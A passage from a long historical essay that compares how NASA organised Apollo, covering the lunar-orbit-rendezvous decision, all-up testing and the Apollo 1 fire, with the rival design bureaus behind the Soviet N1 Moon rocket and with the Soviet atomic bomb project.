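| Lunar orbit rendezvous | One Saturn V carries a main craft, which stays in lunar orbit, and a small lander | Researchers at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, and later Houston | If the two craft fail to meet again, the astronauts cannot get home |

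Lunar orbit rendezvous was attractive because it reduced the mission's weight. Landing from lunar orbit and climbing back each take a speed change of about 2 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 3.0 kilometres per second, the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of e^(4/3), or 3.8. Each ton taken down to the surface and back therefore requires a starting mass of almost 4 tons in lunar orbit, most of it propellant. The heat shield and the fuel for the trip home aren't needed on the Moon, so leaving them in orbit saves a great deal of weight. William Michael, a Langley engineer, calculated in 1960 that this could cut the weight of the whole mission by half or more.

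NASA kept turning down lunar-orbit rendezvous. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) follows John Houbolt, the Langley engineer who promoted the idea. One committee rejected it in June 1961. Another, which included Houbolt, refused to discuss it that summer because the committee's instructions covered only Earth orbit. When he slipped it into the rehearsal for a conference talk in July, a senior colleague told him to "throw out all that nonsense". In November he bypassed all his managers and wrote a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, one of NASA's top officials, fearing he might lose his job for it.

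Sah and Stiglitz's model of a hierarchy predicts this kind of failure, since each committee could block an unpopular idea. The plan survived because Langley let its researchers work on what interested them and Seamans took the letter seriously. Gilruth later said NASA would have chosen the plan even without Houbolt, but Seamans and George Low, another senior manager, remembered Gilruth's group as hostile or uninterested until after the letter. Their account is more believable because neither man had a centre's reputation to protect.

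### How the losing side came to build the winner

By early 1962 Houston's engineers had their own reason to switch to the plan with a separate lander, which would let the astronauts see the ground as they landed. Both of the other plans meant landing the command module on top of a large rocket stage, and the engineers could not find a way to give the astronauts a view of the ground from there. They considered an outside porch and a glass bubble.

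Marshall still preferred Earth orbit rendezvous, which would use more of its rockets and might lead to a space station. Holmes gave the dispute to his deputy, Joseph Shea. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history that Apollo Explorer hosts online, describes how Shea made the two centres sit through each other's presentations from February on. Headquarters also commissioned its own study of the lander, because Holmes and Shea thought a contract run by one of the centres would be less objective. Houston had said the lander would weigh 9,000 kilograms. The study's estimate was 13,600, and Shea used the higher figure in his comparisons.

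By May, Shea and Holmes favoured lunar orbit rendezvous but wanted unanimity. Shea told von Braun privately that Marshall would lose a good deal of work, and suggested that it could take on a lunar base, a roving vehicle and other future spacecraft. On 7 June von Braun's staff spent six hours presenting the case for Earth orbit. He then read out a statement in favour of lunar orbit, which he had written by hand during the meeting. He said it offered the best chance of a landing within the decade and would need less coordination between centres and contractors. He also warned that NASA would probably miss the deadline if it did not choose within weeks.

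Hansen calls this decision altruistic. Shea's offer makes that less certain, although von Braun's technical reasons were good and the offer was vague. Seamans, at headquarters, had long preferred lunar orbit rendezvous but refused to force it on the centres, and von Braun overruled his own engineers at Marshall.

Approval followed quickly. The centre heads and headquarters managers unanimously endorsed the chosen plan on 22 June, and NASA announced it on 11 July. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that Shea's staff had estimated the plan would cost $9.2 billion, against $10.6 billion for either alternative, and allow a landing six to eight months sooner.

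Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, objected. His advisory panel preferred to send two astronauts directly to the surface on a Saturn V, and he thought a NASA table showed a higher risk of disaster for lunar orbit rendezvous. Shea replied that the table contained an error. In September, while von Braun was explaining the plan to Kennedy in front of reporters, Wiesner interrupted to say that it was no good, and he and Webb argued until the president stopped them.

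NASA paid two contractors to study the two-man flight again. They found it feasible but more complicated, slower and less likely to succeed. On 24 October Webb told Wiesner that NASA would award the lander contract unless Wiesner wanted to take his objections to the White House. This was in the middle of the Cuban missile crisis, and Wiesner let the matter drop. *Chariots for Apollo* concludes that Kennedy would almost certainly have backed Webb. Wiesner could delay and embarrass NASA, but he had no budget to start a rival project.

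North American also disliked the decision, because its command module would no longer land on the Moon. A cartoon on the company's walls showed a bored man in the moon telling the approaching spacecraft not to bug him. But the company kept building the command module, and Marshall kept building the rocket. Unlike Glushko after the dispute over the N1's engines, North American had no other sponsor to turn to.

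### Flying the whole rocket at once

Holmes's successor, George Mueller, consulted the centres much less. He came from a company that advised the Air Force on the Minuteman missile, which had flown with all its stages live from the first test flight. NASA had begun testing its smaller Saturn I with a live first stage and water in place of the upper stages, and it planned to test the Saturn V in similar steps.

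In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, dated 31 October, Mueller (1963) told the three centre directors that he wanted "all-up" flights as early as possible. The first Saturn V would fly with all its stages live and a complete spacecraft on top. After two successful flights, the third could carry a crew, although the official schedule would show the first crew on the seventh. He asked for the directors' assessments by 11 November, but NASA had already announced the change on 30 October. A reorganisation put all three directors under him on 1 November.

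A fault in the first stage could destroy two expensive upper stages and a spacecraft, and engineers might struggle to tell which of many new parts had failed. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalls that the plan sounded reckless to him until he heard Mueller's reasons. Mueller argued that a rocket with water ballast would be shorter than the real one, so it would bend and move through the air differently. If NASA corrected that by filling full-size upper stages with liquid hydrogen, it might as well burn the hydrogen.

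All-up testing, in which every stage is live from the first flight, saves hardware only if the stages mostly work the first time. Suppose a rocket has three equally expensive stages, and each fails q times on average before its designers get it right. Adding one live stage at a time takes 3 + 3q flights on average and uses 6 + 6q live stages. All-up testing takes 1 + 3q flights and uses 3 + 9q live stages. It saves two flights on average whatever the value of q, but it uses fewer stages only if q is less than 1. If q is greater than 1, it uses more.

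NASA kept q low by testing each stage on the ground. Marshall built a stand that could hold down the first stage while all five engines fired at full thrust, about 3,400 tons. Douglas fired the third stage at Sacramento, and NASA built another large test site in Mississippi. Johnson, in *The Secret of Apollo*, describes engineers setting off small bombs in the exhaust of Saturn engines to check that combustion would become stable again. Marshall also had simulators that could imitate an engine failure or a gust of wind in flight. The N1's designers, short of time and money, skipped full ground tests of its first stage.

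The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket vibrated violently, two engines on the second stage shut down early, and the third stage would not restart. NASA found the causes with the help of more ground tests and put a crew on the third rocket, which took Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. This was bolder than Mueller's own rule, which called for two successful flights before a crewed one.

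Von Braun recalled that the earlier plan would have needed at least ten flights without a crew, with a landing on perhaps the seventeenth flight instead of the sixth. At the two-month intervals in Mueller's schedule, eleven more flights would have taken nearly two years, which supports von Braun's view that NASA could not have landed in 1969 under the earlier plan. The time saved may have been somewhat less, since step-by-step testing could have started before the upper stages were ready.

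### Making the parts fit

All-up testing also meant that one late contractor could delay everyone. Mueller's memo set a delivery deadline for every rocket and spacecraft. For a launch in January 1967, the first Saturn V had to reach Florida by June 1966 and its spacecraft by May. The launch came ten months late. Central scheduling did not prevent delays, but managers could see from the schedule where to act.

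Marshall's Saturn V office tracked the work with a PERT chart, one of the tools described in NASA's *The Saturn Management Concept*. A PERT chart lists every task and the tasks that must come before it, and the chain of tasks that takes the longest time determines the finishing date. If a rocket stage needs 30 months and the spacecraft needs 24, the spacecraft can run four months late without delaying the launch, but a one-month delay to the stage postpones it. Managers can then send people and money to the stage.

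Another problem was that parts from different firms might not work together. Johnson notes that failures at interfaces, the boundaries between parts, often have trivial causes, such as connectors that don't match. Europe's joint rocket program of the 1960s had this problem. Its central office could not award contracts or direct the engineering, and member countries withheld data from one another. The British first stage worked well in early tests, but every attempt to fly stages from different countries together failed.

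NASA managed interfaces through configuration control. Managers agreed on a detailed description of the design, and any change to it needed approval from a board, which first considered the effect on cost, schedule and neighbouring parts. A contractor could choose how to build its stage, but it could not move a connector that another firm's equipment had to meet.

Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed Minuteman, ran the Apollo program office at headquarters. Each of the three centres had an Apollo office with the same five divisions, for program control, systems engineering, testing, operations, and reliability and quality. A test manager in Houston therefore had a counterpart in Washington and another in Huntsville, and problems could reach Phillips without passing through every layer of a centre's management.

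### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their command module during a launch rehearsal. The cabin contained flammable materials and pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. The inner hatch opened inwards, and the crew could not pull it open against the rising pressure. Investigators suspected an electrical fault but never found the exact source. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

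NASA had a system for approving changes to the spacecraft, but it did not know exactly what was in the cabin when the fire broke out. The review board found that the configuration records did not reflect every change. When North American delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding. Engineers released another 623 after delivery, and 22 of the most recent were missing from the records at the time of the fire.

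Headquarters also knew that the contractor was in trouble. In late 1965 Phillips had led a review of North American and sent its president a harsh critique of the company's management, delays and workmanship. The program office could find problems and demand improvements, but its strongest threat was to cancel the contract. No other firm was building a command module, so canceling would probably have meant missing Kennedy's deadline.

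NASA itself made some of the worst decisions. North American had proposed a cabin atmosphere of oxygen and nitrogen, but NASA insisted on pure oxygen, which was simpler and lighter and had worked on its earlier spacecraft. As with Heisenberg's missing control rods, putting one person or agency in charge did not help correct a mistake made at the top.

NASA did not fly another crew for almost 21 months. It replaced most of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and added nitrogen to the cabin atmosphere while the rocket was on the pad. NASA also tightened its central control. Low took over the spacecraft program and held a weekly board meeting on changes, but NASA and contractor engineers evaluated each change independently of each other.

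### The space programs NASA did not run

Apollo was only one part of the American space effort. The Air Force worked on Dyna-Soar, a small crewed space plane, until December 1963, and then on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a military space station, until 1969. It also ran the CORONA spy satellites with the CIA. The split between NASA and the Air Force caused less conflict than the armed services' contest over satellites before NASA existed, but it still meant two sets of rockets, spacecraft and astronauts.

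These programs did not make Apollo fragmented, because none aimed to land on the Moon and none could take Apollo's money or overturn its designs. They competed with Apollo for engineers, but NASA also gained from them. Phillips, his program management methods and the idea of all-up testing came from Minuteman, an Air Force missile program that NASA had no part in managing.

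## How did rival design bureaus shape the Soviet Moon program?

The Soviet government kept its Moon program secret until 1989, when the newspaper *Izvestiia* described the 4.5-billion-ruble project. Journalists and former participants then published accounts of what had gone wrong, and they repeatedly pointed to the quarrel between Korolev and Glushko over the N1's engines. Participants are not the most reliable judges of a failure, and Chertok (2011), a former deputy of Korolev's, warns in *Rockets and People* that any memoir is subjective. Siddiqi's *Fighting Each Other*, which draws heavily on letters and government documents from the time, supports the view that the quarrel mattered. It also explains how Glushko could refuse to work on the country's most expensive space project and keep his job.

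### How designers won contracts

Korolev's design bureau, OKB-1, worked much like a large American aerospace company. It had produced the R-7 missile and the first satellites, and Glushko's OKB-456 supplied the R-7's engines. By 1961 Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel, who had their own missile design bureaus, were competing with Korolev for space work. Each man ran his bureau as a small empire that needed large contracts to survive.

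The competition was partly official policy. The Ministry of Defence sometimes gave two or more bureaus the same requirements, compared their designs and chose one. The practice went back to the 1930s and gave the military a choice that few Soviet customers had. It resembles the fighter competition in Nelson's model, but this approach saves money only if someone cancels the losing projects, and Soviet officials often didn't.

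The Military-Industrial Commission was responsible for choosing among space projects. The government had created it in December 1957, two months after the first Sputnik, to coordinate all military technology, from tanks to submarines. Most of its leaders came from the missile industry and knew the designers well. They could judge missiles, but they had little idea how to compare a modest spy satellite from Korolev with a winged, ion-powered Mars ship from Chelomei. The designers took advantage of this by exaggerating what their projects could do, promising unrealistic schedules and warning that the Americans were ahead.

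Turning a designer down could also be risky, because some designers had powerful patrons. Korolev had been able to telephone Khrushchev directly since 1956, when one of his missiles carried a live nuclear warhead to its target. Yangel's bureau was in Dnepropetrovsk, where Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, had once been a regional party secretary. The commission often approved several projects for the same purpose to avoid offending a patron.

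The most expensive example was a contest over missiles in the late 1960s, known as the "little civil war". Chelomei and Yangel each lobbied to build the next generation of intercontinental missiles. Brezhnev could not decide between them and paid for both, spending billions of rubles on two similar weapons. The waste was not disastrous, because the military could afford both missiles and both eventually entered service, whereas the Moon program had much less money to spare.

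Design bureaus competed within the Soviet command economy because its leaders owned the bureaus but relied on the designers to tell them what was possible. Siddiqi treats the Soviet atomic bomb project as an exception. It had almost unlimited resources and little competition until the late 1950s.

The N1 began as a rocket that its intended customer, the military, did not want. A June 1960 decree required Korolev's bureau to develop a rocket that could put 60 to 80 tons into orbit. To get the decree approved, Korolev and his colleagues had promised "space battle stations" and other military uses, none of which the military had suggested. In September a general in charge of buying missiles asked what military purpose a 75-ton spaceship would serve. The government told the armed forces several times to propose uses for the N1, but the responsible department never wrote a requirement.

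### How Korolev and Glushko fell out

Korolev and Glushko had known each other since the early 1930s, when they worked at a rocket institute that nearly split over propellants. During Stalin's purges the authorities forced each to denounce the other and imprisoned both. Korolev later served as Glushko's deputy in a prison camp for engineers. They stayed friendly until the mid-1950s. Then Glushko refused to design small steering engines for the R-7 and fell years behind on an engine for another rocket.

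The first open fight was over the R-9, a missile that Korolev wanted to fuel with liquid oxygen and kerosene. Glushko took on its engines reluctantly. His last attempt at a large single-chamber oxygen engine had failed in the early 1950s, as one model after another exploded on the test stand. In November 1959 Korolev wrote to Brezhnev, who then supervised missiles for the Communist Party, and asked him to replace Glushko with Kuznetsov. Glushko protested, and in January 1960 the ministry kept him on and forbade Korolev to test any other engine for the missile. The R-9 eventually flew with Glushko's engines, much later than planned.

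Soviet officials could therefore settle a dispute about engines and enforce their decision. But the R-9 ruling was easy to enforce because it confirmed a contract that Glushko wanted to keep and only required Korolev to stop looking for alternatives. Officials would find it much harder to make an unwilling designer develop a difficult new engine.

By the end of 1960 Glushko had committed his bureau to a pair of storable propellants, nitrogen tetroxide and a hydrazine fuel called UDMH. The military wanted storable propellants for its next generation of missiles, and Glushko won all the contracts for their powerful first-stage engines. If the N1 used the same propellants, he could develop one type of engine for both the missiles and the N1. In March 1961 he told Korolev that he strongly preferred storable propellants for the N1.

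Korolev hedged by paying Glushko to develop engines for storable propellants and Kuznetsov to develop engines for oxygen and kerosene. At first this was a sensible use of parallel approaches. But by the end of the year Korolev had come to prefer Kuznetsov's engines, and Glushko was writing to senior party officials to get the choice reversed.

### What the Keldysh Commission had to decide

Khrushchev gave the dispute to an expert commission under Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences. The commission met for two weeks in July 1962 and considered four combinations of propellants, but the main contest was between these two.

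| Issue | Glushko: nitrogen tetroxide and UDMH | Korolev: liquid oxygen and kerosene |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Oxygen tanks need heavy insulation. If the N1 lifts less with storable propellants, the rocket's layout is at fault | Oxygen and kerosene lift more, even with the insulation |
| Cost | Oxygen is cheap only if one ignores the cost of cooling and storing it | Propellants cost 0.25 million rubles per launch, against 2 million. Engine development needs 8.1 million of investment, against 18.9 million |
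| Safety | Nobody has been poisoned when crews followed the rules. An explosion requires both liquids to leak | Both storable liquids are highly toxic and ignite on contact, so crews need masks and suits and every joint must be tighter |
| Combustion | The propellants ignite by themselves, which helps when 24 engines start together. Large oxygen engines burn unevenly | A new type of engine avoids the uneven burning |

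Korolev's strongest argument for oxygen and kerosene was payload. His engineers' calculations all favoured those propellants, and Glushko's remaining argument was that the rocket should have a different shape.

Propellant cost mattered little, despite the time spent on it. Korolev estimated that, including cooling and other overheads, liquid oxygen cost about 110 rubles per ton and kerosene 80, compared with 181 for nitrogen tetroxide and 2,143 for UDMH. With 2.6 tons of oxidizer for each ton of fuel, a typical mix for both pairs, 2,500 tons of propellant would cost about 250,000 rubles using oxygen and kerosene, and 1.8 million using nitrogen tetroxide and UDMH. These figures are close to his totals for a launch. Even by Glushko's figures, UDMH cost 46 times as much as kerosene. But saving 1.75 million rubles per launch is trivial in a program that cost 4.5 billion.

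In his argument about safety, Glushko considered only launch sites where crews obeyed the rules. In 1960 Yangel's R-16 missile, which used storable propellants, had exploded on its pad and killed nearly 90 people, many of them through exposure to the toxic liquids. Korolev also noted that nitrogen tetroxide is liquid only between about −11°C and 21.5°C. The launch site in Kazakhstan got much colder and hotter than that, so the rocket would need heaters for winter and thicker, heavier tanks for summer.

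Glushko's best argument was that the pressure in a large oxygen engine can start to oscillate so fast and so violently that the engine breaks apart, as his own had done. Korolev's engineers admitted that ordinary oxygen engines had this problem, but proposed to avoid it with staged combustion. A rocket engine burns a little propellant separately to drive the turbines that power its pumps, and most engines of the time then threw that gas away. A staged-combustion engine feeds the gas into the main chamber to finish burning. This wastes less propellant, and the engineers argued that it would also make the burning more stable.

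American engineers avoided such designs because they thought the technology of the time could not support them. Korolev's bureau had built a small one for an upper stage, and Kuznetsov had begun developing larger ones in 1959. Choosing Korolev's propellants also meant relying on a very ambitious engine from a newcomer.

Each man also claimed to be following the Americans. Glushko pointed out that the Titan missile was switching to storable propellants. Korolev found that 19 of 21 large American engines used liquid oxygen. Both had a point, since storable propellants suited missiles and liquid oxygen suited space rockets.

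The commission unanimously chose oxygen and kerosene, citing payload, safety and cost. Later evidence suggests that it was right about the propellants. According to *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history published by NASA, Glushko's own engineers studied the question again in 1973. They found that the N1 would lose considerable lifting capacity with his storable engines and would need so many of them that it would become less reliable. This does not prove that the commission was right to count on Kuznetsov, but it makes Glushko's refusal harder to defend on technical grounds.

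### What Glushko did next

Glushko insisted on a complete redesign of the N1 around his own engines, and several designers and senior officers failed to change his mind. In 1961, before the commission met, he had already offered the same engines to Yangel for a competing heavy rocket without telling Korolev. When that failed, he promoted another of Yangel's designs.

The debate continued after the ruling. In 1964 Glushko raised the propellants again at a meeting about the N1, and Keldysh told him the arguments were "just a waste of time". Glushko then demanded a new study of an N1 with his engines, which reviewers rejected in 1965. That October, he and Chelomei proposed the UR-700, a rival Moon rocket. By contrast, the losers in NASA's 1962 dispute helped build the winning design.

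*Fighting Each Other* gives three reasons why nobody forced Glushko to comply. Sputnik had made chief designers very powerful, and he could claim Khrushchev's personal backing for his engines. He could also always cite some American project to support his position, and officials could not tell real American programs from journalists' speculation. Above all, the military needed him because by the late 1960s he was making the main engines for most of the country's strategic missiles. The armed forces would keep his bureau in business whatever happened to the N1.

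Kuznetsov was in a much weaker position. His bureau was in Kuibyshev, nearly 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and was known for the turboprop engines of the Tu-95 bomber. He had turned to rockets when Khrushchev, who was fascinated by missiles, began cutting work for the aircraft industry. Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the stands at the main Soviet site for testing rocket engines. Kuznetsov received little money for new stands, and it came late.

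The shortage of test stands was probably the most damaging result of the split. The two bureaus could have taken turns using them, but no one with the power to make Glushko give way wanted to delay a missile for the Moon program.

### Two programs to reach the Moon

Chelomei wanted to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. His rocket, the UR-500, later called Proton, used Glushko's storable engines. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, this was a direct challenge to Korolev, whose R-7 had launched every important Soviet spacecraft until then. Both Chelomei and Korolev had access to Khrushchev, and Korolev also had the support of Dmitri Ustinov, who chaired the Military-Industrial Commission.

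The August 1964 decision to attempt a landing did not unite the rival bureaus' efforts. In the summer of 1965, Korolev's bureau was working on a landing with the N1, and Chelomei's on a flight around the Moon with a different rocket and spacecraft. Korolev wrote to the leadership that summer, asking it to end Chelomei's project and move the resources to the N1. He proposed to fly around the Moon in 1967 and land in 1968, using versions of the same rocket. He obviously wanted to protect his own position, but according to NASA's history, the plan made some sense because one program would have served both goals.

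That September a government commission visited both bureaus to compare their progress. Chelomei's deputies showed it wooden models, while at Korolev's factory it saw dozens of technicians working on at least ten metal models of the Soyuz spacecraft. The visit ended Chelomei's spacecraft project after more than a year of spending.

In October the government issued a decree titled "On Concentrating the Forces of Design Organizations", but it was a compromise that kept two separate programs. A stripped-down Soyuz from Korolev's bureau, called the L1, would fly around the Moon on Chelomei's rocket, while the landing would use the N1. It was as if NASA had run one Apollo project for flying around the Moon and another for landing on it. The main reason for the split was that the leadership wanted a success by November 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and nobody expected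 a landing by then.

Korolev had to make bargains even within his own projects. His guidance specialists had designed a system for the L1, but Nikolai Pilyugin, who made the guidance systems for most Soviet missiles, wanted the contract. Pilyugin's design was heavier and used more power, and Korolev's engineers warned that it would delay the L1 by two or three years. Korolev chose it anyway. Pilyugin had been an ally for twenty years and had stayed with him when Glushko and two other leading designers began working with Chelomei.

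The L1 never carried a crew. By January 1969, rocket failures had kept four of its nine launches from reaching their goal, and Apollo 8 had already taken astronauts around the Moon. In April the leadership limited the L1 to automatic flights.

The UR-700 did not get as far. The government funded it while more than 500 organisations were working on the N1, then cancelled the UR-700 in 1968. It probably cost little compared with the N1, since nobody built the rocket. Its greater effect was to give Glushko a reason to keep hoping the N1 would fail.

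### Four launches and four failures

The N1 first flew in February 1969, almost four years late. Its designers had tested the engines one at a time, for a total of more than 100,000 seconds. But they had no stand that could fire the whole first stage, so all 30 engines ran together for the first time in flight.

A system called KORD monitored the engines. If it detected a fault in one, it shut down that engine and the one opposite to keep the thrust balanced. The table gives the causes of the four failures, mostly as investigators established them at the time.

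| Launch | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | All engines shut down after 69 seconds, and the rocket fell about 50 km away | Vibration broke small pipes on one engine. Leaking propellant and hot gas started a fire, which burned through KORD's cables |
| 3 July 1969 | The rocket rose 200 metres, fell back and destroyed its launch pad | A foreign object probably entered an oxygen pump, which had no filter. KORD then shut down almost every engine |
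| 27 June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and began to break up after 48 seconds | The designers had misjudged the air flow around the base, which twisted the rocket harder than its steering nozzles could resist |
| 23 November 1972 | The first stage exploded after 107 seconds, seven seconds before it was due to finish | The official finding blamed one engine. Kuznetsov blamed a broken oxygen pipe |

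Having 30 engines was not a mistake in itself. Suppose that each engine has a 1% chance of failing. A rocket that needs all five of its engines will succeed about 95% of the time, while one that needs all 30 will succeed only 74% of the time. But if the rocket with 30 engines can survive any two failures, its chance of success rises to 99.7%. This holds only if engines fail independently and harmlessly, and the N1's did neither. In February 1969 a leak in one engine started a fire that affected several others, and KORD, which was supposed to contain such failures, shut down the whole stage. It had also switched off two healthy engines before liftoff.

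The second failure came 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. The explosion was one of the most powerful in the history of rocketry, by some estimates equal to about 250 tons of TNT. It shattered windows 40 kilometres away but killed nobody.

In 1971 all 30 engines of the N1 Moon rocket worked properly for the first time, which exposed a force that twisted the rocket. On earlier flights, the gaps left by dead engines had disturbed the air flow enough to hide this force.

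A first-stage test stand might have prevented two or three of these four failures, though engineers would still have needed time to fix the problems they found. Tests would very likely have revealed the vibration, the fire risk and KORD's false alarms, and might well have shown that the pumps needed filters. They could also have reproduced the fourth flight's planned shutdown of the six central engines, which Kuznetsov thought had sent a shock through the pipes. They probably would not have shown the full twisting force, which depended on air rushing past the rocket.

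The investigation of the fourth launch shows how divided responsibility made it harder to learn from failures. Kuznetsov worked for the Ministry of Aviation Industry, while the bureau that built the rocket belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building. His minister had hinted at closing Kuznetsov's rocket work if the engines were at fault, which gave Kuznetsov a strong motive to blame the pipes. He disputed the sensor data even after two institutes had defended it and a panel from his own ministry had rejected his explanation. In 1974 Vasily Mishin, who was Korolev's successor and a friend of Kuznetsov, sent Brezhnev a report that contradicted the official finding and divided the blame between engine and rocket.

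By then Kuznetsov had developed an improved engine that could fire more than once, so engineers could test each one before flight. He had finished testing the first- and second-stage versions in September 1972, two months before the fourth launch. Fitting them to that rocket would have delayed the launch by at least two and a half years. Engineers were preparing a fifth N1 with the new engines for launch in August 1974.

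In May 1974 the leadership dismissed Mishin and merged his bureau with Glushko's, putting Glushko in charge. A month later Glushko suspended all work on the N1. He then proposed a new family of heavy rockets fueled by liquid oxygen and kerosene. One of them, Energia, flew successfully twice in the late 1980s.

### How much of the failure was due to division?

The Soviet Union's late start is much of the reason it did not reach the Moon first. Invention & Technology dates the approval of the N1's development to September 1962, more than a year after Kennedy set his goal, and the decision to land came almost two years after that. Korolev had designed the rocket to lift 75 tons with 24 engines, but a landing needed about 90 tons, so his bureau had to add six engines. The argument over propellants, which lasted from late 1960 to the summer of 1962, caused part of the delay, but most of the delay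 occurred because Soviet leaders were in no hurry to approve a landing.

Even with a perfect N1, the Soviet Union would probably have reached the Moon after Apollo 11. Engineers first fired the main engine of the Soviet lunar lander on the ground in February 1969, five months before Apollo 11. That June, Mishin's most optimistic date for a landing was the end of 1970, and the CIA thought 1972 more likely. The division among design bureaus may well have prevented a later Soviet landing, but there is little reason to think it kept the Soviet Union from landing first.

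The effect of money is hard to separate from the other causes. At the official exchange rate of the time, 4.5 billion rubles was about $5 billion, a fifth of what Apollo cost, although the official rate is a poor guide to what rubles could buy. In April 1969 Mishin gave Brezhnev a list of reasons for the program's poor results, including disorganised industry, too few subcontractors, poor quality control in the factories and workers who had no incentive to do better. Unified leadership would not have solved all of these problems. More money would have helped with the test stand, but the program also spent some of its budget on the L1 and the UR-700.

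The military's hostility did more harm, and it was closely connected with the program's division. In January 1965 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, said that the country could not afford huge space rockets and would not build them. His successor, Andrei Grechko, answered a request for help with "I won't give you personnel. I won't give you money." NASA had a civilian budget, so Webb did not have to persuade generals that the Saturn V would be a useful weapon. Korolev had no customer who wanted a Moon rocket for its own sake. A Soviet agency with its own funds could have paid for Kuznetsov's test stands without asking the missile forces.

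Korolev's death in January 1966 removed the program's most effective advocate. His successor, Mishin, was abrasive, drank heavily and lost the support of several of his deputies, but NASA's history concludes that he had too little money and time and too many demands on him, and that another manager might have done no better. Even at the height of his influence in 1962, Korolev could not make Glushko cooperate. Korolev's success against Chelomei's spacecraft in 1965 suggests he might have kept more support for the N1 had he lived, but its engines were already years behind.

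The most serious alternative explanation is the choice of a harder engine. Kuznetsov might have struggled even with every test stand he wanted, and Glushko's record with large oxygen engines was not reassuring. The commission perhaps should have chosen Glushko's storable-propellant engines despite their lower performance, because they came with an experienced team, military funding and a place to test them. The N1 would have lifted less and might have needed two launches for a landing, but that could still have been better than a superior design that its best-qualified builder refused to work on.

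The later history of Kuznetsov's engines suggests that his design was sound but needed more time. After the cancellation, his team certified the improved version for flight and stored about 150 engines. An American company bought three dozen of them in the 1990s, and in 2013 Orbital Sciences used two on its Antares rocket.

These engines are also evidence that rivalry had some value. If Glushko had kept his near monopoly on large rocket engines, Korolev would have had no one to develop his preferred design. But Siddiqi concludes that officials funded competing projects to limit risk, not to encourage innovation. If one designer failed, another might succeed, and an official who had backed both was less likely to be blamed or to offend a powerful patron. Conant made a similar case for parallel work in 1942, but Groves could take people and materials away from a losing approach, whereas Soviet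 officials usually let the loser keep them.

The government tried to fix this in 1966, when the Military-Industrial Commission ordered designers to circulate a detailed technical plan for any new weapon before they spoke to the top leaders. According to an official history of the Soviet defence industry, the rule cut a lot of wasteful spending. But it came four years after the decision on the N1's engines and did not make Glushko accept that decision.

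The Moon program therefore suffered less from duplicated work than from a ruling that nobody would enforce and the loss of the country's best engine designer, along with his test stands. The UR-700 never left the planning stage, and the L1 tested a rocket stage that the landing program also needed. The Soviet leadership could have prevented the greater damage without abolishing the rival bureaus, either by making Glushko's next missile contract depend on his helping with the N1 or by giving some of his stands to Kuznetsov. Either step would have meant putting the Moon ahead of missiles for a while, which the leadership never wanted to do.

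## Do other national programs fit the pattern, and how much can so few cases prove?

The Soviet leadership had already shown with the atomic bomb that it could put one technology ahead of everything else, so the bomb project is a good check on explanations of the N1's failure. Other programs weaken the case for concentration, because one concentrated program produced a weapon of little military value and some second teams proved useful.

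### The Soviet atomic bomb

Stalin approved research on a uranium bomb in September 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge. A single leader made little difference while the project had low priority. The historian David Holloway estimates that the project employed at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, and he cites a similar total for Germany's uranium work (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *David Holloway’s Interview*, 2018).

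The Soviet Union reorganised its atomic program within two weeks of Hiroshima. A decree by the State Defense Committee (1945) set up a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, who had long run the secret police. The committee had its own staff and an account at the state bank, and it decided how much money, labour and material a new industrial directorate would get. Other organisations could not interfere in the directorate's work, or ask about it, without special permission. Beria also took control of foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. Few programs, if any, match the definition of a concentrated program more closely.

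The resources grew just as fast. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed some 27 million Soviet people and wrecked much of the country. By 1951, according to Holloway, the program involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, gives only 63,208 for the same year, which probably leaves out miners and builders.

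Like Groves, the committee paid for several routes. Kurchatov had chosen plutonium as the main route in 1943, but the government also built gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation plants to enrich uranium. The first bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, used plutonium. Chernyshev says the diffusion plant first reached 75% enrichment that November, while Holloway says the project had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. On either account, a program that relied on uranium alone would have finished later.

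Espionage makes it harder to credit this success to organisation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb and told them that reactor plutonium fissions spontaneously. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov nevertheless reject the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. They have a point, since a stolen design does not produce plutonium, but it does remove much of the uncertainty that makes parallel approaches worth paying for.

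Even with the design, the Soviet project took four years from Beria's appointment to its first test, which Kurchatov had originally planned for 1947. The Americans had needed less than three years from the day Groves took command.

A shortage of uranium did much to slow the Soviet bomb program. Soviet mines produced about 7 tons in 1945, and the first Soviet reactor, which started up in December 1946, held 35 tons of uranium metal and 13 tons of uranium dioxide. Much of the difference came from Germany, where Khariton helped find 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide in May 1945. Kurchatov thought this find had saved a year. Chernyshev argues that a crash program before August 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because the country had too little uranium. The argument excuses Stalin's slow start, but the tonnages support it. However, an earlier program could also have begun prospecting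 earlier.

Comparing the Soviet bomb program with the N1 moon rocket is informative because both belonged to the same state. The bomb program shows that Soviet institutions could run a concentrated program when the leadership insisted. But *Fighting Each Other* calls the bomb perhaps the most expensive Soviet scientific project ever, so the two programs differed in money and priority as well as in organisation.

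### Operation Warp Speed

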